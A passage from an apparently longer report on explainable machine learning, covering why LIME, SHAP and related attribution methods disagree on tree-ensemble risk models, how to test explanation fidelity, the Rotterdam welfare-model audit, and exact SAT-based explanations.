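| Surrogate tree | What small tree comes closest to the whole model? | Depth, training cases, error measure | Usually, but new cases can change the tree |

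## When explanation methods disagree about the same model

An analyst who runs two explanation methods on the same score often gets two different lists of reasons. Sometimes both are correct. LIME gave the late filer's delay 0.4 and interventional SHAP gave it 0.20 because they compared it with different things. In other cases, one list is mostly random noise, or the two methods have compared the person with different people. An agency needs to know which has happened before it shows either list to a caseworker.

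### Measuring disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. All but one thought the numbers from different methods could not be compared. They instead looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the score.

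Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the top k inputs on each list, ranked by size regardless of sign:

- Feature agreement is the share of the k inputs that appear on both lists.
- Rank agreement is the share that appear on both lists in the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear on both lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement is the share that match in both position and sign.

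The other two measures compare how the lists order a set of inputs that the user picks. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when both lists put those inputs in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs of those inputs that both lists put in the same order.

Here are two invented lists of the top five inputs for one parent in a child maintenance model. A plus sign means the input pushes the prediction towards a missed payment.

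| Position | TreeSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payment last quarter (+) | Missed payment last quarter (+) |
| 2 | Job change (+) | Income (−) |
| 3 | Income (−) | Job change (+) |
| 4 | Age of the case (−) | Age of the case (+) |
| 5 | Arrears (+) | Number of children (+) |

Four of the five inputs appear on both lists, so feature agreement is 4/5 = 0.8. Only the missed payment and the age of the case hold the same position on both, so rank agreement is 2/5 = 0.4. The age of the case has opposite signs on the two lists, so only three of the shared inputs match in sign, and sign agreement is 3/5 = 0.6. Only the missed payment matches in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 1/5 = 0.2.

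For the four shared inputs there are six pairs, and the lists differ only on job change and income. Pairwise rank agreement is therefore 5/6 = 0.83. For Spearman's coefficient, two inputs have each moved one place, so

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / [4 × (4² − 1)] = 0.8

Agreement between the same two lists can range from 0.2 to 0.83 depending on the measure, so a claim that two methods "mostly agree" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

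Feature agreement also depends on the number of inputs. If a model has only seven inputs, any two top-five lists must share at least three of them, and two random lists would have a feature agreement of 0.71 on average. With 20 inputs, that average falls to 0.25.

### How often methods disagree, and how people choose

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to two tabular datasets. One covered 4,937 defendants, with seven inputs each, and the models predicted whether COMPAS had rated each defendant high risk. The other, German Credit, covered 1,000 loan applicants, with 20 inputs each. They trained a random forest and a boosted model of 50 trees each, as well as a logistic regression and a neural network. Four of their six explanation methods need the slope of the score, which trees don't have, so for the two ensembles they could compare only LIME with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that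 works for any model by sampling sets of inputs.

LIME and KernelSHAP disagreed about as much on the random forest as on the boosted model. On the COMPAS data, longer lists of important inputs were less likely to match in order, whichever model the researchers explained. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, and the researchers attribute this to its larger number of inputs. They also suspect that disagreement grows with a model's complexity. Their evidence is mainly that disagreement on the neural network was similar to or greater than on the logistic regression, so we can't tell from it whether explanations would disagree more for 1,500 trees than for 50.

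Random sampling can explain little of the disagreement on COMPAS, because the researchers ran KernelSHAP on all 128 possible subsets of the seven inputs and gave LIME enough artificial cases for its results to stabilize.

The researchers then showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations of the neural network. When participants saw a disagreement, they picked KernelSHAP 67 percent of the time and one of the slope-based methods only 7 percent of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, and 23 percent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

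Fourteen participants had seen explanation methods disagree in their own work. Seven of them followed a personal rule of thumb, five had no way of resolving the disagreement, and two measured fidelity. The paper's prominent finding that 86 percent used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do is based on 12 of these 14 people. It is still believable, because the same problem came up in the interviews and nobody described an established procedure.

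Choosing by intuition is the most worrying of these habits, because an explanation that looks wrong may accurately describe a model that is wrong. If the researchers who studied pneumonia deaths had rejected the explanation in which asthma lowered the predicted risk, they would have missed the fault in the model.

### Three comparisons from 2026

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-risk model that uses a small neural network to combine four boosted models and another neural network. The data covered 32,581 loan applications, each coded as 17 inputs. To rank the inputs for the whole model, they averaged the size of the SHAP values over 100 applicants and used LIME explanations for 50.

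The two top-ten lists shared eight inputs. Two random top tens out of 17 inputs would share about six, and would share eight or more about one time in twenty. The order of the eight shared inputs matched less well. Of their 28 pairs, 20 were in the same order in both lists and eight were not, which gives a Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) of 0.43. Unrelated lists would produce a tau at least this far from zero 18 percent of the time. Only one input appeared in both top threes, and the input LIME ranked first, owning a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP.

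Eight inputs are too few to show whether the two orders are related. The rankings are also averages over many applicants, so they don't show how often the two methods would give the same applicant conflicting reasons. The comparison does show that two rankings can share many of their top ten inputs and still differ in the top three.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, studied how rounding one input affects explanations. The model was a random forest of 200 trees that predicted from American census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel kept the forest fixed and explained its predictions for the same 120 people, first with exact ages and then with ages rounded to three, five or ten values. With three bins of equal width, for example, everyone under about 41 was given an age of 29.2.

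Patel also re-ran each method on the exact ages with new random seeds to measure how much the explanations varied when only the seed changed. Age's share of the explanation varied about five times as much under LIME as under KernelSHAP. Rounding the ages changed KernelSHAP's value for age by 2.4 to 59 times this noise across all six versions of the experiment, but it changed LIME's coefficient for age by more than its noise in only two. In the other four, an analyst who compared a single LIME run before rounding with a single run after it could not have separated the effect from chance.

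The order of the inputs hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. A caseworker who read only the top three reasons would usually have missed real changes in the numbers. Repeated explanations of 120 people are enough to show that noise can obscure an effect at these settings, which included 5,000 artificial cases for each LIME explanation. But the experiment covers only one forest and one rounded input, and it mostly compares each method with itself. The noise figure for KernelSHAP doesn't apply to TreeSHAP, which uses no random sampling once the analyst has fixed the background data.

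*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on a random forest trained on German Credit. It displays the average attribution for each range of an input, along with the number of rules in the forest that use that range. All three methods associated long loans, large loans and savings under 100 Deutschmarks with bad credit, but their results for age differed. All three showed higher risk for the youngest applicants. TreeSHAP and LIME also showed lower risk for several older groups, while KernelSHAP's attributions were close to zero for most other age groups.

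The researchers judged agreement by eye and calculated no score, so their results can illustrate disagreement but not measure it. They also interviewed three experts, who all thought the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made a prediction. Three interviews are enough to find faults in a design, but not to show that comparing methods improves decisions.

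### Why the lists differ

Some methods measure different things. LIME's coefficient is the effect of having a characteristic rather than not having it, while a Shapley value compares the person with an average. Suppose one applicant in ten owns a home outright, and owning one lowers anyone's risk by 10 percentage points. LIME's coefficient has a size of 10 points for every applicant. The Shapley value has a size of 9 points for an owner and 1 point for everyone else, so its average size is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 points. This may partly explain why owning a home ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP in Pratama and Tseng's model.

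Signs can differ for the same reason. If an analyst switches off LIME's bins, its coefficient for a numerical input is a slope. Suppose older maintenance cases carry more risk, and this parent's case is newer than average. The slope is positive because the risk would rise if the case were older. The Shapley value is negative because the parent's risk is lower than it would be with a case of average age. This would explain the opposite signs in the invented lists without either list being wrong.

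*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes LIME, KernelSHAP and six other methods as simple approximations of a model near one case. The methods differ in what they count as near and how they penalize errors. No method gives the best approximation for every definition of "near", so an analyst can say which is best only after choosing a definition.

The background data can also differ. KernelSHAP estimates the same quantity as interventional TreeSHAP, so if both use the same background data and explain the same output, their results can differ only because of sampling error. The gap for age in Kathirgamanathan and colleagues' forest should therefore disappear with matching settings and enough samples, and users would be wrong to read it as a disagreement between two independent methods.

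Correlated inputs cause disagreement between methods that fill in missing inputs differently. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, illustrate this with the model

score = 3 × x₁ × x₂ + x₃ + 2 × x₄

in which x₃ is −1 or +1 with equal probability, x₄ tends to be higher when x₃ is +1, and the average score is zero. Take a person with x₄ = 1. If the other inputs are unknown and the analyst draws them from everybody, the expected score is 2. If the analyst draws them only from people who also have x₄ = 1, x₃ averages 0.76 and the expected score is 2.76. The extra 0.76 belongs to x₃ in the model's formula, but x₄ carries information about it.

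Interactions cause explanation methods to disagree even when inputs are unrelated. In the same model, suppose x₂ is −1 or +1 with equal probability, independently of x₁, and x₁ averages zero. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the interaction adds 3 to the score. A partial dependence plot shows no effect for x₁, because it averages an effect of +3 for half the population and −3 for the other half. The Shapley value splits the 3 evenly between the two inputs, so x₁ gets 1.5. A method that measures how much the score drops without x₁, as permutation importance does, assigns the full 3 to x₁.

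Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* that permutation importance, SHAP and partial dependence can differ on a single case only if the model contains interactions between inputs, provided all three use the same background data. In one random forest that predicted bicycle rentals, the working-day input ranked second by permutation importance and fourth by SHAP, but had no importance by partial dependence. In that model, working days hardly change the total number of rentals, but they change the hours at which people ride.

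The remaining cause is sampling noise, which affects LIME, KernelSHAP and anchors. It is the easiest cause to remove, because the analyst can take more samples.

### Finding the cause

An analyst can separate these causes by removing them one at a time, starting with noise, because noise can look like any of the others.

| Check | What the analyst does | If the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the runs | Re-run each method on the same person with new random seeds | Sampling noise caused it |
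| Match the settings | Use the same background, the same output scale and the same way of filling in missing inputs | The comparison group, the scale or the treatment of missing inputs caused it |
| Group overlapping inputs | Treat related inputs as one and recompute | The methods were dividing shared credit differently |
| Look for interactions | Split the cases on a suspected partner input and explain each part separately | The input's effect depends on its partner |
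| Compare the questions | Write down what each number measures, with its units | Nothing closes; both lists may be right |

Suppose the analyst applies these checks to the invented maintenance lists. Job change and income swap places four times over ten LIME runs, so their order on that list is noise. Arrears tend to follow missed payments, and path-dependent TreeSHAP can attribute the effect of one to the other. When the analyst switches to the interventional version and treats both inputs as a single "payment record", that combined input ranks first under both methods. The age of the case still has opposite signs because LIME gives a slope and SHAP gives a comparison with the average. The analyst can now tell the caseworker that the payment record matters most, that job change and income matter about equally, and that the case is newer than usual.

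The first check requires the difference between methods to be clearly larger than the difference between runs of one method. Patel's benchmark makes this comparison for the effect of rounding, and it takes only some extra computing time. An analyst should compare ranks or shares of the total, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP values have different units.

Interactions are harder to check for in real data because an input may interact with several others. Laberge and colleagues suggest showing partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance together to warn of interactions. If the three methods give an input very different importance on the same background data, it probably interacts with another input. The analyst still has to find out which one, and 30 inputs form 435 pairs.

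### Do the proposed remedies work?

Averaging several runs of one method is sensible because it reduces noise without changing what the number means. But averaging different methods mixes numbers that measure different things. For late filing, the average of LIME's 0.4 and the Shapley value of 0.20 is 0.30, which is neither the effect of filing late nor the difference from the average claimant. Pratama and Tseng rescaled both sets of scores, averaged them and passed on the top four inputs. They concluded that the combined ranking was an artefact of the rescaling rather than a consensus.

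In *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, Pirie proposes combining explanations and giving more weight to the more robust ones. This should reduce the influence of a noisy method, but it can't make two methods measure the same thing, and a robust explanation can still fit the model poorly.

Another proposal is to report only the inputs that all the methods place in their top lists with the same sign. In the invented lists, that would leave the missed payment, job change and income. The caseworker gets a shorter list that looks safer, but because interactions cause disagreement, this rule tends to remove inputs whose effects depend on other inputs, such as the working day in the bicycle model. Laberge and colleagues object to both averaging and selective reporting because neither involves finding out why the methods disagree.

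They prefer to explain the model by region. A small tree divides the cases into groups within which the model has fewer interactions, and the analyst then explains each group using its own members as the background. In the toy model above, a split on x₂ creates a group where x₂ = 1, so the interaction term becomes 3 × x₁. Within that group, partial dependence, the Shapley value and the permutation method all give x₁ a value of 3.

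This works well on the data that researchers have tried. Laberge and colleagues tested it on random forests and boosted models for six datasets. They found that explanations get smaller in any small group, so even random splits reduce disagreement. Their trees reduced it more than random splits did, and more than an ordinary tree whose groups produced the smallest explanations. For the census income data, every tree they fitted to a random forest first separated married from unmarried people. The attribution of age then turned negative for older married people but stayed positive for older unmarried people. Explanations that compared each person with the whole population had blurred this difference.

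Herbinger and colleagues extended the approach to disagreement that comes from correlated inputs. The table gives their results for models of bicycle rentals as the percentage of the original disagreement that remained on test data. A tree three tests deep creates up to eight groups.

| Model and cause of disagreement | One test deep | Two tests deep | Three tests deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting, interactions | 30 | 12 | 4 |
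| Random forest, interactions | 30 | 11 | 4 |
| Boosting, correlated inputs | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Random forest, correlated inputs | 37 | 18 | 16 |

Bicycle rentals are a favourable case, because the pattern of use changes abruptly between working days and weekends. Herbinger and colleagues warn that gradual changes may require many groups, which makes the explanation harder to read. They reduced the two kinds of disagreement separately, and removing both at once may take many more splits.

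Splitting people into groups can also hide the effect of the feature used for the split, which should worry a public agency. Within the group where x₂ = 1, x₂ does not vary, so its Shapley value falls from 1.5 to zero. If the split were on marital status, the explanation for a married person would no longer list marriage as a reason, even though the model treats married people differently. The explanation therefore has to include a description of the group. Laberge and colleagues recommend reporting the tree along with the regional results, but an agency could easily drop the tree from a caseworker's screen to save space.

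Grouping inputs avoids some of this disagreement. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad prove that the methods they study all give the same explanation once no interactions remain between groups of inputs. In the toy model, all three methods would assign 3 to the group containing x₁ and x₂. The caseworker would learn, correctly, that the combination matters, but not how much each input contributed. For a parent with a new job and a low income, that may be more accurate than a separate score for each.

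Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model itself by training neural networks with a penalty for disagreement between explanation methods. According to Laberge and colleagues, this tends to make the model more linear, as their proof would lead one to expect. An agency willing to restrict its model to get consistent explanations may as well try an additive model.

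The most useful remedy is to choose the method that fits the intended use before anyone sees the results. A caseworker who wants to know why a parent scored higher than parents just below the cutoff needs interventional Shapley values with those parents as the background. Someone looking for a mistake in the file needs to know how the score would change if one entry were different. A developer who wants to remove an input needs to know how much accuracy the model would lose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tree ensembles, along with a discussion of the alternative that follows correlations when inputs are structurally connected. That default is reasonable for explaining why someone received a score, but it doesn't serve the developer or the person checking the file.

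Choosing the explanation method in advance also limits abuse. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) points out that a developer with several conflicting explanations can pick the one that makes an unfair decision look acceptable. To prevent this, an agency can record the method, version, background data and settings when it approves the model, and require a written reason for any later change.

### What agreement is worth

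Two methods can agree and both be wrong. Split-path contributions and path-dependent TreeSHAP both attributed the late filer's prediction to the move, because both rely on the same averages inside the tree. LIME and interventional SHAP share a different weakness, their use of unrealistic records. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have little in common.

Methods can also agree on an answer that is accurate about the model but misleading about the decision. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, SHAP ranked a previous default sixteenth out of 17 inputs and the lender's grade for the loan second. Pratama and Tseng note that the grade already reflects the applicant's credit history. If a second method also ranked the default near the bottom, that would confirm that the model makes little direct use of it, but the applicant would still not learn that the default had helped to produce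 a bad grade.

*XALIGN* warns that agreement between explanation methods does not make a model correct, fair or causally valid. Its German Credit forest was right about 76 percent of the time on the test records, and about 70 percent of the applicants in that dataset are good risks. Even if three methods agree about this forest, they are explaining a model that is only slightly more accurate than approving everyone.

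*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that someone who receives one explanation of one case cannot conclude anything definite from it about how a complicated model, such as a random forest, decides. The developer would also have to guarantee that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for similar cases. A matching explanation from a second method does not solve this problem, because it concerns the same case. An auditor who can run the model can learn more than a claimant who has only a letter explaining the decision, because the auditor can test similar cases.

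Two explanation methods can disagree even when both describe the same forest correctly. In Kathirgamanathan and colleagues' display, all three methods linked other instalment plans to credit risk in one direction, while the number of rules indicated the opposite. The rule count includes tests deep in the trees that few applicants reach, whereas the attributions reflect how far the score moves. An analyst who investigates such a conflict may find a rare group that the model treats oddly, which they would have missed by keeping only the explanation that looked more sensible.

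## Testing an explanation against what the model does

Anyone who can run the model can check an explanation against the model's outputs. This is more informative than comparing two explanations with each other, which can't show that either is right. Each of the five main tests of fidelity can pass a bad explanation or fail a good one, so a result is useful only to someone who knows what the test can detect.

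### Do the numbers add up?

The quickest test is to check that the Shapley values for a case add up to the score minus the average background score, on the scale the agency says it uses. Suppose a caseworker's screen shows a parent's risk as 60 percent, an average background score of 27 percent, and contributions of +1.2, +0.5 and −0.3. The contributions total 1.4, but the two percentages differ by only 0.33. This is because the contributions are in log-odds. A risk of 27 percent is −1.0 on that scale, and adding 1.4 gives 0.4, which converts to 60 percent. The values are therefore correct but mislabeled. If the total is wrong on every scale, the software may have explained a different version of the model, which is a danger for an agency that trains a new version every month, as DWP does.

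Passing this test proves little, because split-path contributions and the two versions of TreeSHAP all pass even though they divided the late filer's score in three different ways. LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to the score, so LIME can fail the test without being wrong. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) argue in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that forcing attributions to add up generally doesn't help with the questions people ask, which are mostly about what would happen if an input changed.

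### Does a useless input get credit?

An analyst can add a column of random numbers to the records after training. The model doesn't use that column, so any importance an explanation assigns to it is an error. Both versions of TreeSHAP assign it exactly zero because no tree splits on it, and LIME assigns it zero apart from sampling noise.

That makes the test too easy for tree methods. They go wrong when the trees split on an input whose value makes no difference to the score, such as "moving" in the four-leaf tree. A harder version uses inputs that appear in the trees but that the analyst can change in every record without altering any score. Path-dependent TreeSHAP fails this version because it gives "moving" an attribution of 0.06. Attributions meant to measure information will also fail it, though this is not an error by their own standard.

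Adding the random column before training is a different test, because the model may learn to use it. This complicates a recent benchmark for tabular data. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) trained a neural network on each of three artificial datasets, which had 5,000 records and 20 inputs each. Only five or six of the inputs affected the outcome. The table shows how much of the total attribution went to the others. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, uses the slope of the score.

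| Artificial dataset | AGOP-IxG | SHAP | LIME | If every input got equal credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7% | 16% | 17% | 75% |
| Nonlinear, few inputs | 24% | 41% | 62% | 75% |
| Interactions | 40% | 50% | 63% | 70% |

On the two harder datasets, the networks fitted their training records perfectly but got only about 85 percent of new records right. They had probably memorized some accidental patterns in the useless inputs, so an explanation that credited those inputs may have described the network correctly. Katakam took the "true" attributions from the formula that generated the data, not from the network. For the harder datasets, these attributions were also slopes multiplied by inputs, which is close to how AGOP-IxG works and may have favoured it. LIME's decline is easier to believe, because a straight line fits these two datasets badly. The benchmark did not include tree ensembles,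 which AGOP-IxG could not explain because trees have no slopes.

### Can the method find a planted rule?

With real data, nobody knows for certain which features a model relies on. An analyst can avoid this problem by creating data in which only one feature helps predict the outcome.

A tester can check an explanation by replacing every outcome in a file of past maintenance cases with a coin flip, so that none of the real inputs predicts the outcome. The tester then adds a meaningless yes/no field, such as whether the folder is blue, and sets it to "yes" whenever the new outcome is a missed payment. A model trained on these records can reliably beat 50 percent accuracy only by using the folder field. If it ignored that field, its chance of getting 600 or more of 1,000 test cases right would be less than one in a billion. If the model is accurate, a good attribution should therefore give the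 folder field nearly all the credit.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) ran this test on bird photographs with planted changes such as watermarks and blurring. They trained 100 neural networks and examined the 70 percent that were more than 95 percent accurate. None of the five attribution methods consistently gave nearly all the credit to the altered part of the image. SHAP did best, giving that part 69 percent of the credit on average when it covered 40 percent of the image.

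Zhou and colleagues also warn against designing such tests as if only the presence of a mark were informative. A parent whose folder isn't blue gets a low score because of the folder, so the folder deserves the credit in that case too. A tester who expected it to get credit only when it was blue would reject a correct explanation.

A planted rule produces an unusually simple model, so a method that explains it correctly may still fail on 1,500 trees full of interactions. Random forests also need a more lenient pass mark, because at many branching points the folder won't be among the inputs the computer may choose from, and some trees really will use noise. The test assesses a method in general, so a caseworker can't use it to check whether the reasons given for one parent are right.

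### Does changing the important inputs change the score?

The most direct way to test an explanation is to change the inputs it cites and run the model again. For a person who filed late and had also moved, changing the filing date lowers the score, but removing the move doesn't change it. Split-path contributions ranked the move as the most important factor, so they fail this test.

Analysts often automate the test. They replace the top-ranked input with an average value or another person's value, then do the same to the next input, and record how quickly the score moves. This can mislead when either of two facts is enough to produce the result. Suppose a model flags every parent who has missed a payment or has arrears, and this parent has done both. Removing the missed payment leaves the flag in place, so the missed payment appears to have no effect. Zhou and colleagues point out that the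 same happens to whichever input the analyst removes first. Changing both at once would show their effect, but the analyst rarely knows which inputs to combine, and 30 inputs form 4,060 groups of three.

The altered records may also describe impossible people, such as a 44-year-old who is still at school, so a large change in the score may have little to do with age. Interventional SHAP and LIME rely on similar records, so the test can repeat an explanation's error and appear to confirm it. It helps to change related inputs together, or to use values from real people who are otherwise similar. The AXE evaluation method avoids altered records by checking how well the inputs named as important predict the model's output for real cases.

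Another way around the problem is to blank out the top-ranked inputs in all the records and train a new model. If the ranking was right, accuracy should fall quickly. Katakam did this with census incomes and credit card defaults, removing up to half the inputs in the order given by each of five explanation methods. Average accuracy during the removals ranged from 78.8 to 80.1 percent for incomes and from 74.9 to 76.7 percent for defaults, so the test barely separated the methods. With the default data, removing inputs could hardly lower accuracy, because the full network was only 77.4 percent accurate and predicting that no customer would default would have been right about 78 percent of the time.

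A worse flaw of retraining is that the new model can use another field in place of the deleted one. If two fields record house moves and the original model uses only one of them, deleting that field leaves performance unchanged because the new model uses the other instead. The test then wrongly implies that the original model did not rely on the deleted field.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a short proof based on this kind of substitution. If one of two near-equal models relies more on the first field and the other relies more on the second, a ranking that is faithful to each model must put a different field on top. A ranking that stays the same for both is wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two fields unranked. For boosted trees, the paper gives the ratio between the credit assigned to two correlated inputs as 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. That ratio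 is about 5 when ρ is 0.9, although the paper's experiments showed that the formula needed correction. An agency that retrains monthly should therefore repeat its tests on each new model.

### Does the attribution match the curve?

An analyst can also vary one input across its whole range, hold the rest of the record fixed and plot the score. For a tree ensemble, this gives an exact curve with little computation, because the score can change only at that input's cut-offs, which are listed in the model file. An input with 40 cut-offs needs 41 runs.

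An input with a positive attribution need not have a rising curve, and one with a zero attribution need not have a flat curve. For example, suppose two invented models use only the number of days a report is late. Half the background claims are 0 days late and half are 60 days late.

| Days late | 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, model A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Score, model B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

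A claimant who is 30 days late scores 0.5 under both model A and model B. The background average is 0.3 for both, so lateness gets a Shapley value of +0.2 in each case. Reporting ten days sooner would have lowered the score under model A and raised it under model B. Nobody could tell from the +0.2 which model the agency was using, but they could find out by running the model once more with the claimant 20 days late.

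Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this, which appeared in a journal in 2024. It covers every attribution method with two properties. The values must add up to the score minus the background average, and when a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input must get what it would get on its own. Shapley values have both. Now take one person, one input and two rival descriptions of how the score behaves as that input moves a little, such as "it rises" and "it falls". Someone who sees only the attributions and has to choose between the descriptions faces the limit

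specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity is the guaranteed chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit, so using the attributions is not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

The theorem requires that the input can take a range of values around the person's own and that some of the background lies outside the small range in question. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to match either description nearby and vary as needed elsewhere. Neural networks are this flexible, but linear models are not. The proof uses models made of connected straight pieces, so it does not strictly cover tree ensembles, whose predictions change in steps. But the two invented models show that trees can have the same problem.

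The guarantee also concerns the worst model in the family, and real models may behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets and moved each input by up to 10 percent of its range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP was close to guessing, both at predicting which direction would raise the output and at finding inputs that mattered locally. LIME and slope-based methods sometimes did much better, but not reliably. The study's version of LIME sampled only close to each person, so its results are weak evidence about the standard program, which counts much more distant points as near.

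Shapley values are meant to compare a person with a background, not to describe the slope, and +0.2 is a correct comparison under both invented models. But people do read them as describing the slope. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results. They advise stating the question precisely and then running the model as many times as needed to answer it.

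Curves that vary one input at a time often describe impossible people at their far ends, and they miss effects that appear only when two inputs change together. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, because ten inputs with 20 cut-offs each give 21^10, or about 17 trillion, different records.

### What altered cases showed in Rotterdam

In 2023, Lighthouse Reports and WIRED investigated Rotterdam's welfare model, which used gradient boosting. They had obtained the model and its training data, so instead of relying on the city's description, they could give the model invented recipients, change a characteristic and see how the score changed. They concluded that the model discriminated by gender and ethnicity, scoring women and people who spoke little Dutch, among others, as riskier.

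A list of the model's most important inputs could not have settled this, because importance scores don't show whether an input raises or lowers the result. If two files differ only in the recipient's sex and get different scores, the model is treating the sexes differently, whatever explanation is given for its scores. Having the training data also matters, because it gives testers a realistic population to rank a file against. Rotterdam investigated people near the top of a ranking, so a higher score changed someone's treatment only if it moved them past other recipients.

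Changing only the recorded sex in a case can reveal discrimination or miss it, because the change tests only the model's direct use of that field. If women more often work part-time and the model gives part-time workers higher scores, women will score higher on average even though switching the sex field changes nothing. If a file records the same trait in several places, such as several language fields, changing only one produces a contradictory record. Altered cases also can't show whether the scores are accurate, because that requires comparing scores with real outcomes.

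An operator can make explanations look benign, so auditors need access to the model itself.

With that access, an auditor can do more than try examples. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) describes how to make a logic solver search a random forest for two records that differ only in protected characteristics, such as sex, and get different decisions. If the solver finds such a pair, the auditor can show it as a concrete case. If it proves that no such pair exists, the auditor has ruled out direct discrimination for every possible record, which can't be done by testing invented recipients, however many are tried.

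### Exact logical explanations

The same kind of solver can explain a single decision. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, look for a set of facts that guarantees the decision and from which no fact can be dropped. If v is the person's record and S the set of facts, the requirement is

for every possible record x: if x matches v on all the facts in S, then decision(x) = decision(v)

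Suppose again that the agency flags scores of 0.5 or more. Anyone who files late scores 0.6, whether or not they have moved, so "filed late" alone guarantees the flag. "Moved" does not guarantee it, and adding "moved" to "filed late" changes nothing, so "moved" belongs to no minimal set and is irrelevant to this decision. An anchor makes a similar claim but needs to hold for only about 95 percent of sampled records, while an exact explanation must hold for all of them.

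Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate the method with three small trees that vote on whether a patient has heart disease. The patient has blocked arteries, chest pain and poor circulation, and weighs 70 kilograms. Two of the trees vote yes. The majority stays at yes for any weight and any circulation, as long as blocked arteries and chest pain are held fixed. If either one can also vary, the majority changes to no for some combination of values. The explanation is therefore "blocked arteries and chest pain".

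A program finds such a set as follows:

1. It turns every test in every tree into a true/false variable, and writes down which combinations lead to which leaf.
2. It adds the rule for combining the trees, and the demand that the decision be different from the person's.
3. It fixes all the person's facts and asks the solver for a record that satisfies everything. None exists, because the person's own record gets the original decision.
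4. It frees one fact and asks again. If there is still no such record, the fact was unnecessary and stays free. If there is one, the fact goes back.
5. It repeats step 4 for every other fact. Whatever is still fixed at the end is the explanation.

For boosted trees, the solver must compare sums of leaf values instead of counting votes. Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, treat this as an optimization problem and find the largest margin by which a rival outcome's total could exceed the current one's. If that margin is negative, the decision cannot change. In an example with six small trees that identify iris flowers, a petal length of 1.4 centimetres gives the species setosa a total of 0.723. The closest rival can reach only 0.641 whatever the other measurements are, so petal length alone is a complete explanation.

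A person can have several minimal sets, and the order in which the program frees the facts determines which one it finds. Finding the smallest one takes more computation. Each time a candidate set fails, the solver produces a group of facts whose change could reverse the decision. Every valid explanation must contain at least one fact from each such group, so the program collects the groups, picks the fewest facts that include one from each, and tests that set. It repeats this until a set passes.

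These guarantees take a lot of computation. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that even checking whether a set of facts is a minimal explanation of a random forest belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. The computation is still manageable for small models. Izza and colleagues report an average of under a second per explanation on 28 of 31 datasets, using forests of 100 trees three to six tests deep. Explanations of boosted models with 50 trees per outcome took about 3 seconds on average and 42 at most.

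Explanations take much longer to compute for larger models. *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports an average of 0.72 seconds per explanation for XGBoost models with around 400 distinct paths from top to leaf. For models of handwritten digits with 10,000 to 15,000 paths, the average was about 3,770 seconds (just over an hour). At that speed, explaining one month of DWP's cases, about 100,000, would take one computer 12 years, and DWP's model could have 50 times as many paths.

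Rounding the model might help. When Hu and colleagues rounded the leaf values of the digit models to one decimal place and used a different solver, the average time fell to 144 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy. The explanation is then exact only for the rounded model, so an agency would also have to make its decisions with that model.

The length of the explanations is the other practical obstacle. In Izza and colleagues' forests, the average explanation had 6 facts for a dataset with 10 inputs, 18 for one with 57, and 36 for one with 60. A caseworker can't do much with 36 facts. Sets of facts that could reverse the decision if changed were shorter, averaging 7 for the dataset with 60 inputs, and are probably more useful to staff.

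Explanations are long partly because the definition covers every combination of values, so an explanation may need extra facts just to exclude records that nobody could have. An analyst can add rules that forbid such records, if someone knows the rules. The software also needs checking. Izza and colleagues left a rival toolkit, PyXAI, out of their comparison because an earlier validation study had found that its supposedly exact explanations could be incorrect or redundant.

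### Do Shapley values credit irrelevant facts?

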